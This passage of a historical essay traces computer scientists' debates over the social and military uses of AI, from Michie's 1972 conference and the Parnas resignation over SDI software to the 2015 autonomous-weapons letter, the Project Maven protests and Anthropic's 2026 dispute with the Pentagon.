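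Michie first called the meeting *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*, but by the time it took place the title was *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*. The new title shifted the focus from what researchers ought to do to what will happen. In April 1971 Michie planned to discuss threats such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's confidence in their own intellect. The final agenda gave about as much room to benefits, including aids for artists and a greater "mental life" for ordinary citizens.

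Powell suggests that money may explain part of the change in scope. The mathematician James Lighthill was then reviewing British AI research for the government, and Michie knew that the report would probably turn funding away from his work. He therefore had reason to defend his laboratory by talking about benefits. The timing fits this explanation, but Powell has no letter in which Michie gives it as his reason, and she presents it only as a possibility.

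### Risks listed and action postponed

The group named several dangers, according to Green's outline of the discussion. People might lose freedom as machines took over decisions, and lose control as systems became too complex to understand. Automated networks might run cities with no regard for human values. Machines might help "political megalomaniacs", or give democratic governments better ways to detect, persuade and coerce their citizens. The group also feared cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

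Michie handed out the same forecasting survey on the first and last days of the conference. He asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and when there would be significant industrial benefits. He also asked whether human intellectual life would improve, stay the same or wither, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". He later gave the survey to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results as a graph. He had justified the conference to the Rockefeller Foundation with a paper by his former colleague Richard Gregory. Gregory had used the example of a machine judge to argue that such questions were moral and that measuring outcomes could not settle them.

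The participants discussed some remedies, including state monitoring of large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But the conclusion they all signed committed them to nothing. In it, they acknowledged that computing was already having important social consequences and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. This comes close to agreement without compliance, although nobody at the villa was pressing the group to do more.

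McCarthy's reason for waiting, according to the speech he prepared for the meeting, was that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they could in 1972. This speech is better evidence of his view than the remark that it was "too early to speculate", which Powell also attributes to him. She takes that phrase from a book in which Margaret Boden says that McCarthy refused to attend, but Powell herself shows that he did.

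His argument has some force. Researchers later largely abandoned the symbolic methods of 1972 for neural networks, which led to many of the harms on the list, so detailed rules for the programs of the day might not have addressed those harms. But monitoring large databases did not depend on how a program reasoned, and neither did auditing programs, which Michie recommended that November. The plan to wait also had no end point, because the group did not say what a machine would have to do before it was time to act. Anyone who waits for AI to give advice about AI also has to build it first. Michie's readings for the meeting did not include Wiener's 1960 paper on machines that act too fast for people to correct.

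Michie wanted to continue and sought £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for it. He then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai, but failed each time to find enough money and participants. He turned increasingly to historians and politicians, including the Labour minister Shirley Williams.

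The meeting therefore suggests that Weizenbaum was less of a lone heretic than he is made out to be. Michie's readings included Weizenbaum's 1972 article on the computer's impact on society, and both men worried about incomprehensible programs, side effects and people's image of themselves. Weizenbaum differed in wanting researchers to give up some of their work at once. When he said so in a book, Michie accused him of "demagogy".

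### After the book

Weizenbaum kept his tenured post at MIT until he retired in 1988, but his relations with colleagues were strained. In 1977 he told the *New York Times* that he had "pronounced heresy", and *The New Republic* reports that colleagues once called him a "carbon-based chauvinist", meaning that he was prejudiced against artificial beings that did not yet exist.

Weizenbaum had more friends outside computing than within it. The historian Zachary Loeb, who has studied his letters to the technology critic Lewis Mumford, describes him as lonely in his field and stresses how much he drew on people outside it. Mumford and the linguist Noam Chomsky both recommended the book, as Greenberger noted, and it won enthusiastic reviews in journals that seldom covered technical subjects. These allies brought Weizenbaum readers, but they also made it easier for McCarthy to treat the book as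 political. The academic reviews that Sarasin collected were mixed. The sociologist Robert Bierstedt sided with Weizenbaum's humanism, while the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson found Weizenbaum's criticism private and idiosyncratic.

In October 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed *The Fifth Generation*, a book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck about Japan's plan for intelligent computers. Writing in The New York Review of Books, he quoted the book's warning to intellectuals who ignored the computer, omitting the word "computer", and remarked that a reader could take the passage for a speech by Goebbels. He attacked its picture of a robot that would listen tirelessly to lonely old people. He also told AI students that most of the companies likely to recruit them worked on better ways to kill people, and that students should know "the end use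 of their labor". He also campaigned against missile defence in the 1980s.

That December the magazine printed a reply from Feigenbaum and McCorduck, along with Weizenbaum's answer. They called him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor, said the robot was an obvious joke, and complained that he had been casting them as charlatans or fiends for a decade. Weizenbaum answered that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years and that he had only ever praised Feigenbaum's research. He added that they had ignored his charges of poor scholarship, including that they had cited a work by John von Neumann that he believed did not exist. He was right that they had not answered those charges, and they did not mention military work either. But Weizenbaum had opened his review with Goebbels, which made it easy for them to reply with jokes.

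No laboratory is known to have given up speech recognition or automated therapy because of Weizenbaum's writing. He found a warmer welcome in Germany, where he moved in 1996. Two documentaries portray him, and a research institute in Germany is named after him.

Opinion of his book is still divided. Sarasin thinks it was out of date almost at once, because Weizenbaum wrote about "the computer" as a large machine serving powerful institutions just as engineers were designing small ones for individuals. Apple's first mass-market computer went on sale in 1977. But Sarasin concedes that the book's general warning about an artificial intelligence that keeps people company and grows ever more like them is still timely. In 2023 OpenAI's head of safety wrote that she had felt "heard & warm" during an emotional conversation with the voice version of ChatGPT. She had never tried therapy, but thought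 this was probably what it was like.

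## Computer scientists against missile defence and military AI programmes in the 1980s

When Weizenbaum told AI students in October 1983 to think about the end use of their labour, the American government was starting two military programmes that needed much of that labour. One paid directly for AI research, and the other was a proposed shield against nuclear missiles that would depend on some of the largest and most complicated software ever written. Computer scientists organised against both, and the best-known critic was a military consultant who had not objected to weapons work before.

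### Two programmes and their money

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), formerly ARPA, had paid for much of the early work in AI. Its plan for the first programme, *Strategic Computing* (1983), came out that October. DARPA wanted a driverless vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. According to a news report by Schwartz, the budget rose from $50 million to $95 million in fiscal year 1985, and Pentagon officials told Congress that men and computers would become "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems".

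President Reagan had proposed the second programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), that March, when he asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme, which the press called Star Wars, would use sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Its battle-management software would have to detect the launch, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the SDI Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge, hoped to spend $33 billion on research and testing over six years. That averages $5.5 billion a year, more than fifty times the 1985 budget for Strategic Computing.

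Military money dominated American computer science and electrical engineering, as it had in Wiener's day, Finn and DuPont (2020) note in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*. DARPA had historically given computer science about 10 per cent of its budget, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985). That was a large sum for a young field. Koch and Peterson (2024) write in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that government funders gave AI huge grants with little oversight until the late 1980s. An AI researcher who criticised Strategic Computing might therefore be criticising the agency that paid for their laboratory.

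### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Organised opposition began before either programme existed. In October 1981 researchers from Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) started a discussion group on PARC's message system, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. They worried about the role of computers in nuclear war. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career working on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system. The group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1982 and copied the structure of Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members used their medical expertise to oppose nuclear war.

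PARC was a convenient place to start CPSR because it was known among researchers as somewhere to work on computing without pressure to apply for DARPA grants. Early members told Finn and DuPont that PARC's managers did not support their activism but never threatened them over it. Elsewhere, a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities because so much research depended on military money.

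Finn and DuPont think that CPSR avoided direct retaliation partly because it presented its activism as a moral choice rather than a labour dispute. Nearby chip manufacturers, by contrast, fired union organisers. But CPSR's members also had secure professional jobs, unlike the immigrant women on the chip production lines, and that security may have protected them as much as the way they presented their activism.

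Ornstein, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, all of PARC, led CPSR's criticism of Strategic Computing. The group argued that the software for both military programmes would probably contain errors, so the government should not build the systems. In a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985), CPSR's first president, discussed one proposed remedy, mathematical proofs that programs are correct, which researchers were learning to produce for small operating systems and compilers. Such a proof shows only that a program matches a description of what it should do. If the description omits something important about the world, a program proved correct can still do the wrong thing.

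CPSR's members disagreed about whether to argue that militarising computing was wrong or only that the machines would not work, and Suchman often led these discussions. The technical argument suited a group whose authority came from its expertise. But any sponsor could weaken it by promising better software, because it gave no grounds for opposing a system that worked.

### David Parnas resigns

In May 1985 SDIO invited David Parnas to join a panel on computing for battle management, at $1,000 a day. Parnas was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada and a leading authority on organising large programs. He had advised the US Navy for more than a decade and had helped develop software for a fighter-bomber. He attended the panel's first meeting, spent two weeks writing eight short essays and resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*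 called this the first known resignation by a scientist SDIO had hired.

In the essays *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he had not previously opposed defence research and that his conclusions did not rest on politics. This made him difficult to dismiss as someone who disliked all weapons, and earlier critics of SDI could not say the same.

Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In much traditional equipment, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so an engineer who has tested it at several points can trust it in between. Software can behave quite differently when a single value changes, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Computer hardware also has many states, but unlike software, most of it is built from copies of small circuits that manufacturers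 can test exhaustively.

Programmers cope by trial and error. They release a program once new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy their managers, then fix it in use. Parnas gave military examples: programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.

Missile defence would make this process impossible. Its programmers could not know the requirements, because the enemy would design the warheads and decoys and could change them on the day of the attack. No one could test the system realistically without a nuclear attack. Simulations would be less useful than they seem, because their programmers would have to make the same guesses about the enemy as the programmers of the defence. A real attack might be over in thirty minutes, leaving no time to find and repair an error. The software would have to work the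 first time, even as the enemy destroyed an unpredictable share of the system's sensors, weapons and communication links.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". In a debate at Stanford that December, he argued that software no one could trust would be more than a waste of money, even if the system happened to work, according to a CPSR member's account in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985). Americans would not trust the shield, so they would keep their nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union would have to assume that the shield might work and would plan accordingly, to America's disadvantage.

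### Why AI would not help

Some officials hoped that AI would write the missile defence software. Major Simon Worden of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) had said that human programmers could not write it, so AI systems would have to write and debug it. *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an electronic newsletter about computer failures, reprinted his remark.

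Parnas distinguished two meanings of AI. Some people used the term for any program that solved a problem that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding programs of this kind, but each depended on a close study of its own problem and offered no general method that could be applied to missile defence. Others used the term for rule-based programming, in which researchers ask experts for their rules of thumb and add another rule whenever the program meets a case it cannot handle. Parnas thought this method dangerous because nobody fully understands the resulting programs or can predict how they will fail. The method also depends on having experts to imitate, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

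Mathematical proof did not reassure him either. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and SDI had no specification to prove its software against. Computers can now write and check far longer proofs, but the lack of a specification remains a problem, because even a perfect programmer would still need to know what the enemy's decoys will look like.

### Taking the money anyway

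Several people told Parnas that they knew nobody could build the software but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest, since Americans were willing to pay only because they had been given hope of a defence. In the essays he said he was no expert on morals and left the question open, but Mohr quotes him as writing in his resignation letter that scientists had a duty to tell the president they had "no technological magic" to offer.

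Parnas's moral argument depended on his technical one. A researcher who was sure that the shield could not work, and took SDI money without saying so, was helping to mislead the people who were paying. But the argument gave no reason to refuse the money to researchers who thought Parnas was wrong about the software, because they could believe that the shield might work and accept funding in good faith.

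Parnas also doubted that the money would buy much good research. In his experience, the officials who chose military software projects often did not understand what they were buying, and good results went unnoticed among expensive reports that nobody read. He added that every member of the SDIO panel stood to profit if the programme continued. This interest is a reason to check the panel's conclusions carefully, but it does not show that they were wrong.

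Parnas became blunter after he left the SDI panel. In a *Peace Magazine* interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI was not real had told him, without embarrassment, that it was "good for my laboratory". He returned to his reasons for leaving in the essay *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (Parnas, 1988). A Stanford University course page lists the rules he drew from the affair: professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore ethics, and must make sure that they are solving a real problem and not merely pleasing their superiors.

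### McCarthy's reply

Commander James Offutt of SDIO answered mildly, telling Mohr that Parnas was probably right about current programming techniques, but that SDI was a research programme and its panel had the task of finding better ones. He thought simulation would make realistic testing possible.

John McCarthy, who had attacked Weizenbaum's book nine years earlier, was much harsher. In a letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) wrote that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. He pointed out that AT&T's telephone-switching program had 50 million lines, several times the estimate for SDI, and had worked well as soon as it went into use. He explained in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985) that he had made his case to three influential members of Congress at the suggestion of the physicist Robert Jastrow, a prominent defender of SDI.

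McCarthy mainly argued that no principle of computer science shows that programmers cannot write and debug a particular program. Parnas replied in the RISKS Forum that McCarthy was criticising essays he had not read. Parnas said he had argued only that nobody could know whether the program was right. McCarthy had admitted in the same exchange that he was unfamiliar with research on software engineering, Parnas's speciality.

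McCarthy's criticism was fair in some cases. In *Statement on SDI* (1985) he quoted the computer scientist Anthony Ralston as saying that there was no prospect in the foreseeable future of writing 10 million correct lines of code. Parnas was not always as careful as he claimed, either. He told the Los Angeles Times that he did not believe anybody was going to build the system, and he introduced his essays as an explanation of why many computer scientists thought such systems "cannot be built". His considered argument was narrower and stronger than the version most newspaper readers saw.

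The telephone network was a poor comparison, however, because a telephone company can lose thousands of calls and recover while its customers redial, and no enemy designs calls to defeat it. Martin Moore, a software analyst at RCA, offered a better one in the RISKS Forum. He had written most of the software for the central computer in a Cape Canaveral system that destroys stray missiles before they reach populated areas. Nobody could test the system fully without deliberately destroying a missile, yet he judged the risk of failure acceptably low. His example shows that engineers sometimes trust a system they cannot fully test, although stray missiles, unlike an enemy's, are not designed to deceive the people tracking them.

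McCarthy also accused the critics of partisanship, as he had accused Weizenbaum. In a later letter, he wrote that SDI's opponents were mainly people who had opposed every other defence programme (McCarthy, 1987). That description did not fit Parnas, who was still a Navy consultant when he resigned.

### What the panel conceded

The panel's other members took Parnas more seriously than McCarthy did. Jim Horning, a computer scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, spent a day with them in August 1985 and described the visit in the RISKS Forum. They accepted Parnas's judgement that nobody could produce the software described in the Fletcher Report, an earlier government study of missile defence, with the techniques of the time. Two of them, Charles Seitz and Richard Lau, said they would not be satisfied with recommendations that failed to address the critics. The critics appear in the minutes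 of the previous day's meeting as an unpaid "red team", a military term for people assigned to find weaknesses in a plan. Another member, Richard Lipton, was more impatient and asked how anyone could call the panel's proposal impossible before the panel had made one.

The panel's final report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), appeared in December. It thanked Parnas among the people who had helped. The panel concluded that the computers and software were within reach of technology that "could be developed within the next several years", but it conceded a great deal:

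- The software would contain errors simply because of its size.
- Nobody could carry out a full-scale test short of a war.
- AI, automatic programming and mathematical proof would not be enough in themselves.
- Most of the designs proposed so far were not feasible, because they demanded software that was too complicated to write or test.

The panel blamed contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and assuming they could add the software later for less than 5 per cent of the total cost. It wanted to reduce what the software had to do. In the Fletcher Report's model, every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to its task, whereas the panel preferred loosely connected groups of satellites that could act largely on their own. It estimated that tight coordination, such as preventing two weapons from firing at the same target, would improve performance by only about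 20 per cent in some cases. If the groups hardly depended on one another, engineers could test a few and estimate how the whole system would perform, much as the Air Force test-fires single missiles to judge its arsenal.

The panel also set an easier goal than Reagan's for the first versions of the system. These would make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, but would not be nearly perfect. In February 1986 SDIO circulated the report with a memo that quoted its finding of feasibility and agreed that battle management might be the hardest part of the project.

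### The debates

CPSR sponsored a public debate at MIT in 1985, with Parnas and Weizenbaum on one side and Seitz and the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, on the other. The computer scientist Kevin Bowyer later built a teaching module around recordings of the debate. In *“Star Wars” Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) judged that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it. In his deliberately simplified summary, Parnas said that the system could not be tested, and Seitz answered that it could be built.

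Lipton, a former student of Parnas's, tried to answer the point about testing at Stanford on 19 December. According to the Arms-Discussion Digest, he agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher design and proposed a system with no central management. Each satellite would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, and different companies could write the software for different satellites. Engineers could then test each satellite separately. Parnas replied that the satellites would still form a system, and that the difficulty of the task would force them to share information.

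Parnas also objected that the case for several layers of defence assumed that the layers would fail independently. The debate's moderator put the Soviet arsenal at about 9,000 strategic warheads. Suppose three layers each stop 90 per cent of the warheads that reach them. If their failures are independent, 900 warheads get past the first layer, 90 past the second and 9 past the third. But if whatever fools the first layer also fools the other two, all 900 get through. Testing satellites one at a time cannot show which will happen, because that depends on whether the enemy finds a trick that works on all of them. Using software from different companies would make a shared programming mistake less likely, but would not help if every company had made the same wrong guess about Soviet decoys.

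### Researchers who refused the money

Physicists led a campaign on American campuses in which researchers pledged neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. Researchers with a laser laboratory to maintain gave up more by signing than theorists whom SDIO would never have funded, so the number of signatures is not a measure of how much work the signers withheld. Moore expected governments eventually to give some computer system power over life and death for the whole planet, and feared that if the best engineers refused to work on it, worse ones would build it.

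The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers, who had reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976, went further and refused all military funding, even for apparently harmless projects. He told the Dublin student newspaper Trinity News that the armed forces certainly paid for some virtuous research, but he regarded his refusal as "a testimony", which had to be "clear and visible to be useful". Colleagues will probably not notice if a researcher makes careful moral distinctions between the military projects he accepts money for and those he refuses.

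Kuipers turned down some extremely tempting research offers, according to Trinity News. He became a professor at the University of Texas and later at the University of Michigan, so refusing did not keep him out of the field. His success is weak evidence of how much the same choice harmed young researchers who could not pay for students or equipment without DARPA funding.

### What became of the critics and the programmes

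Parnas's dissent did surprisingly little harm to his career. He told *Peace Magazine* that he had expected to lose all his military contracts immediately, but did not. By 1987 he no longer wanted American ones, because he had stopped regarding the US military as a force for security. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, though he did not rule out other weapons. He said SDI had opened the eyes of "the voluntarily blind like myself". His curriculum vitae lists a major 1998 research award from software engineers and a 2001 prize from a German association of computer scientists for peace. His reputation, his professorship in Canada and the weakness of the replies to his main argument probably all protected him.

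Parnas had less success with his demand that scientists tell the president and the public they could not provide the shield. SDIO agreed that the software was a serious problem but continued the programme. The panel addressed many of his objections when it recommended simpler designs, and Horning's account shows that it considered the critics' arguments as it worked. But the Fletcher Report had already warned against leaving the software until last, so Parnas cannot take all the credit for that advice.

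Parnas also told a congressional committee on 3 December 1985 that nobody could have confidence in the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Congress's cuts to SDI's budget requests are poor evidence of his influence. When his resignation became public, Congress had already taken $400 million from the previous year's request, and Mohr was reporting that it would probably cut at least $700 million more.

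The government never built the complete shield Reagan had described, but missile defence survived in smaller forms. Bowyer notes that in 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, was willing to deploy some systems before engineers finished testing them. Rumsfeld argued that even a defence that did not work properly would make an enemy hesitate. Parnas's technical argument has little force against someone who wants a defence even while accepting that it may fail.

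Strategic Computing ran from 1983 to 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). *Computer technology*, a review of that book in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that DARPA had to satisfy armed services with little patience for research that did not lead to major weapons. There is no comparable evidence that CPSR's criticism changed the programme. CPSR's leaders at PARC did not work for DARPA, so they could not threaten to stop the work, whereas Google employees later could over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video.

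As the Cold War ended, CPSR turned towards privacy and civil liberties. It ran short of money, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, paid for much of this work. Finn and DuPont find that CPSR began by trying to limit military computing and came to campaign for the growth of information technology.

Government support for AI did shrink in the late 1980s, but Koch and Peterson attribute this to disappointment with projects that had not lived up to their early promises. Officials still wanted military AI that worked, so they started to judge AI programs by their scores on standard tests, using tasks of military and commercial interest.

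## Refusals to build military AI, 2015–2026

The computer scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1980s mostly argued that nobody could trust the software. Thirty years later, AI researchers worried about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, because they expected these weapons to work and to be cheap.

### The open letter of 2015

Stuart Russell had the idea for a public letter on autonomous weapons, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised it. Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh presented it at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The first signers included more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI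 weapons* (2015). Fourteen signers were current or past presidents of the field's professional bodies. The totals later reached 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. Some signers worked at Google and Facebook, and Demis Hassabis signed as head of Google DeepMind.

The signers objected to machines such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria, which they thought would be feasible "within years, not decades". They did not object to cruise missiles, or to drones whose human pilots choose every target. They acknowledged that autonomous weapons could spare the soldiers of the side that owned them, but argued that this would make it easier to go to war. Their main argument was that developing these weapons would start an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or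 costly materials, so once one major power pressed ahead, the others could mass-produce them too, and terrorists and dictators would then buy them on the black market.

The signers wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and warned that AI weapons could turn the public against AI in general.

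A ban is also harder to enforce because these weapons are cheap. If any state can build them from ordinary parts, inspectors will struggle to tell whether a state has complied, and a government that distrusts its rivals has a reason not to sign. The signers proposed no way to check compliance and did not define "offensive" or "meaningful". They also gave up little by signing, since they asked governments to act and did not promise to refuse any work themselves.

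### Five days against KAIST

In 2018 Walsh asked more of his colleagues when he called on them to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities. That February KAIST had opened a research centre on defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join the global competition to develop autonomous arms. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, Walsh had been asking KAIST since early March what the centre was doing.

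On 4 April more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit it, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) lists all the signers, who included Russell and two pioneers of neural networks, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Lucy Suchman and Benjamin Kuipers, who had opposed military computing in the 1980s, also signed.

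KAIST answered within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also promised that it would do no research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, the assurance the researchers had asked for. Walsh still had questions, because he had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. But the signers ended the boycott on 9 April, after five days.

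The boycott probably worked so quickly because a research university needs foreign colleagues and because Shin could meet the demand by making a statement, without closing the centre or ending its partnership with Hanwha. He presented his promise as a restatement of existing policy, and the signers secured no inspections, so his statement does not show whether any of the four projects changed.

### Project Maven

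Google's employees could threaten more than cancelled visits, because they would have to write the software the Pentagon wanted. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven (recounted in Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). The project used image recognition to detect and track vehicles and other objects in video that government drones had recorded over wide areas.

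In a letter reprinted in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018), Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the company's Pentagon AI project and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". More than 3,100 had signed by the time The New York Times reported on it, according to the extract in CNAS's *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* gives a total of nearly 4,000.

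Managers resisted at first. Diane Greene, who led Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war': Google employees protest work for the Pentagon*. A spokesman said that most people had signed before Google could explain the work, which the company called "non-offensive". This was narrowly true, since the software labelled objects and did not fire weapons, but the labels could help officers decide what to strike. Maven fell outside the ban that the 2015 signers wanted, because people still chose the targets. The employees took a much broader view of their responsibility and wrote that they could not outsource it to third parties.

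About a dozen employees resigned in May, by Gizmodo's count. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published a set of AI principles. The company pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

The employees got less than they had asked for. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and its pledge covered weapons rather than all warfare technology. The Pentagon's project also continued, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Still, Google did change course, and staff pressure is the most likely cause. Managers defended the contract in April and gave it up in June, after the letter and the resignations. Google's later conduct also suggests that the protest had worked. Laura Nolan, who resigned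 from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to organise.

### Cloud contracts, dismissals and a deleted pledge

The principles affected Google's bidding for a time. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles. But Google had said from the start that it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google and three other companies to share a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. A customer can use rented computing, which is not a weapon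 in any ordinary sense, to run image recognition without the supplier necessarily finding out.

In April 2024 employees who opposed Nimbus occupied Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week, saying that they had disrupted their colleagues' work. Some of the dismissed workers denied this and complained to the federal labour board that Google had punished them for a lawful protest. The sit-ins gave Google a reason to dismiss people regardless of their opinions, so the dismissals alone do not prove retaliation. But they showed other employees that protesting could get them fired.

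In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles, six years and eight months after making it. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the company's explanation, which cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The letter had opposed only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, so he was not strictly contradicting himself. That spring several hundred DeepMind employees in London sought to join a union, partly because of the deleted pledge.

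### Anthropic's two limits

At Google, employees had refused work that their managers wanted. At Anthropic the management itself refused, so the penalty came from the customer.

The US government began using Anthropic's Claude models for defence and intelligence in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

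In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive justified each limit differently. American law lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not prevent mass surveillance. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI was too unreliable to run them. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. His objection was closer to Parnas's doubts about missile defence than to the 2015 letter, whose signers feared weapons that worked well.

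On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might spy on it or sabotage its systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to comply. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

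On the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon's formal letter of 4 March was narrower. Amodei, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

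### What staff at rival companies did

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the same two uses, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). When Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. They warned that the blacklisting would harm the whole American AI industry. One of them was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had far more standing than most of the Maven protesters.

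Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Staff and customers had pressed for this concession at the same time, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the staff.

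Google's employees had less success. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that in late April about 600 people, from DeepMind and the cloud business among others, asked Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified military work. Google still signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces. The contract states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google would have to remove any safeguard that interfered with a lawful use. The DeepMind researcher Alex Turner,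 who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful".

By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, roughly a quarter as many as the Maven letter. Some employees did not know about the letter or the contract, because Google had never clearly told its staff about the deal. Laura Nolan thought layoffs had weakened workers and that companies now hoped to replace engineers with AI. Replacing them would further reduce the scarcity of talent that Belfield credited for the activists' earlier successes.

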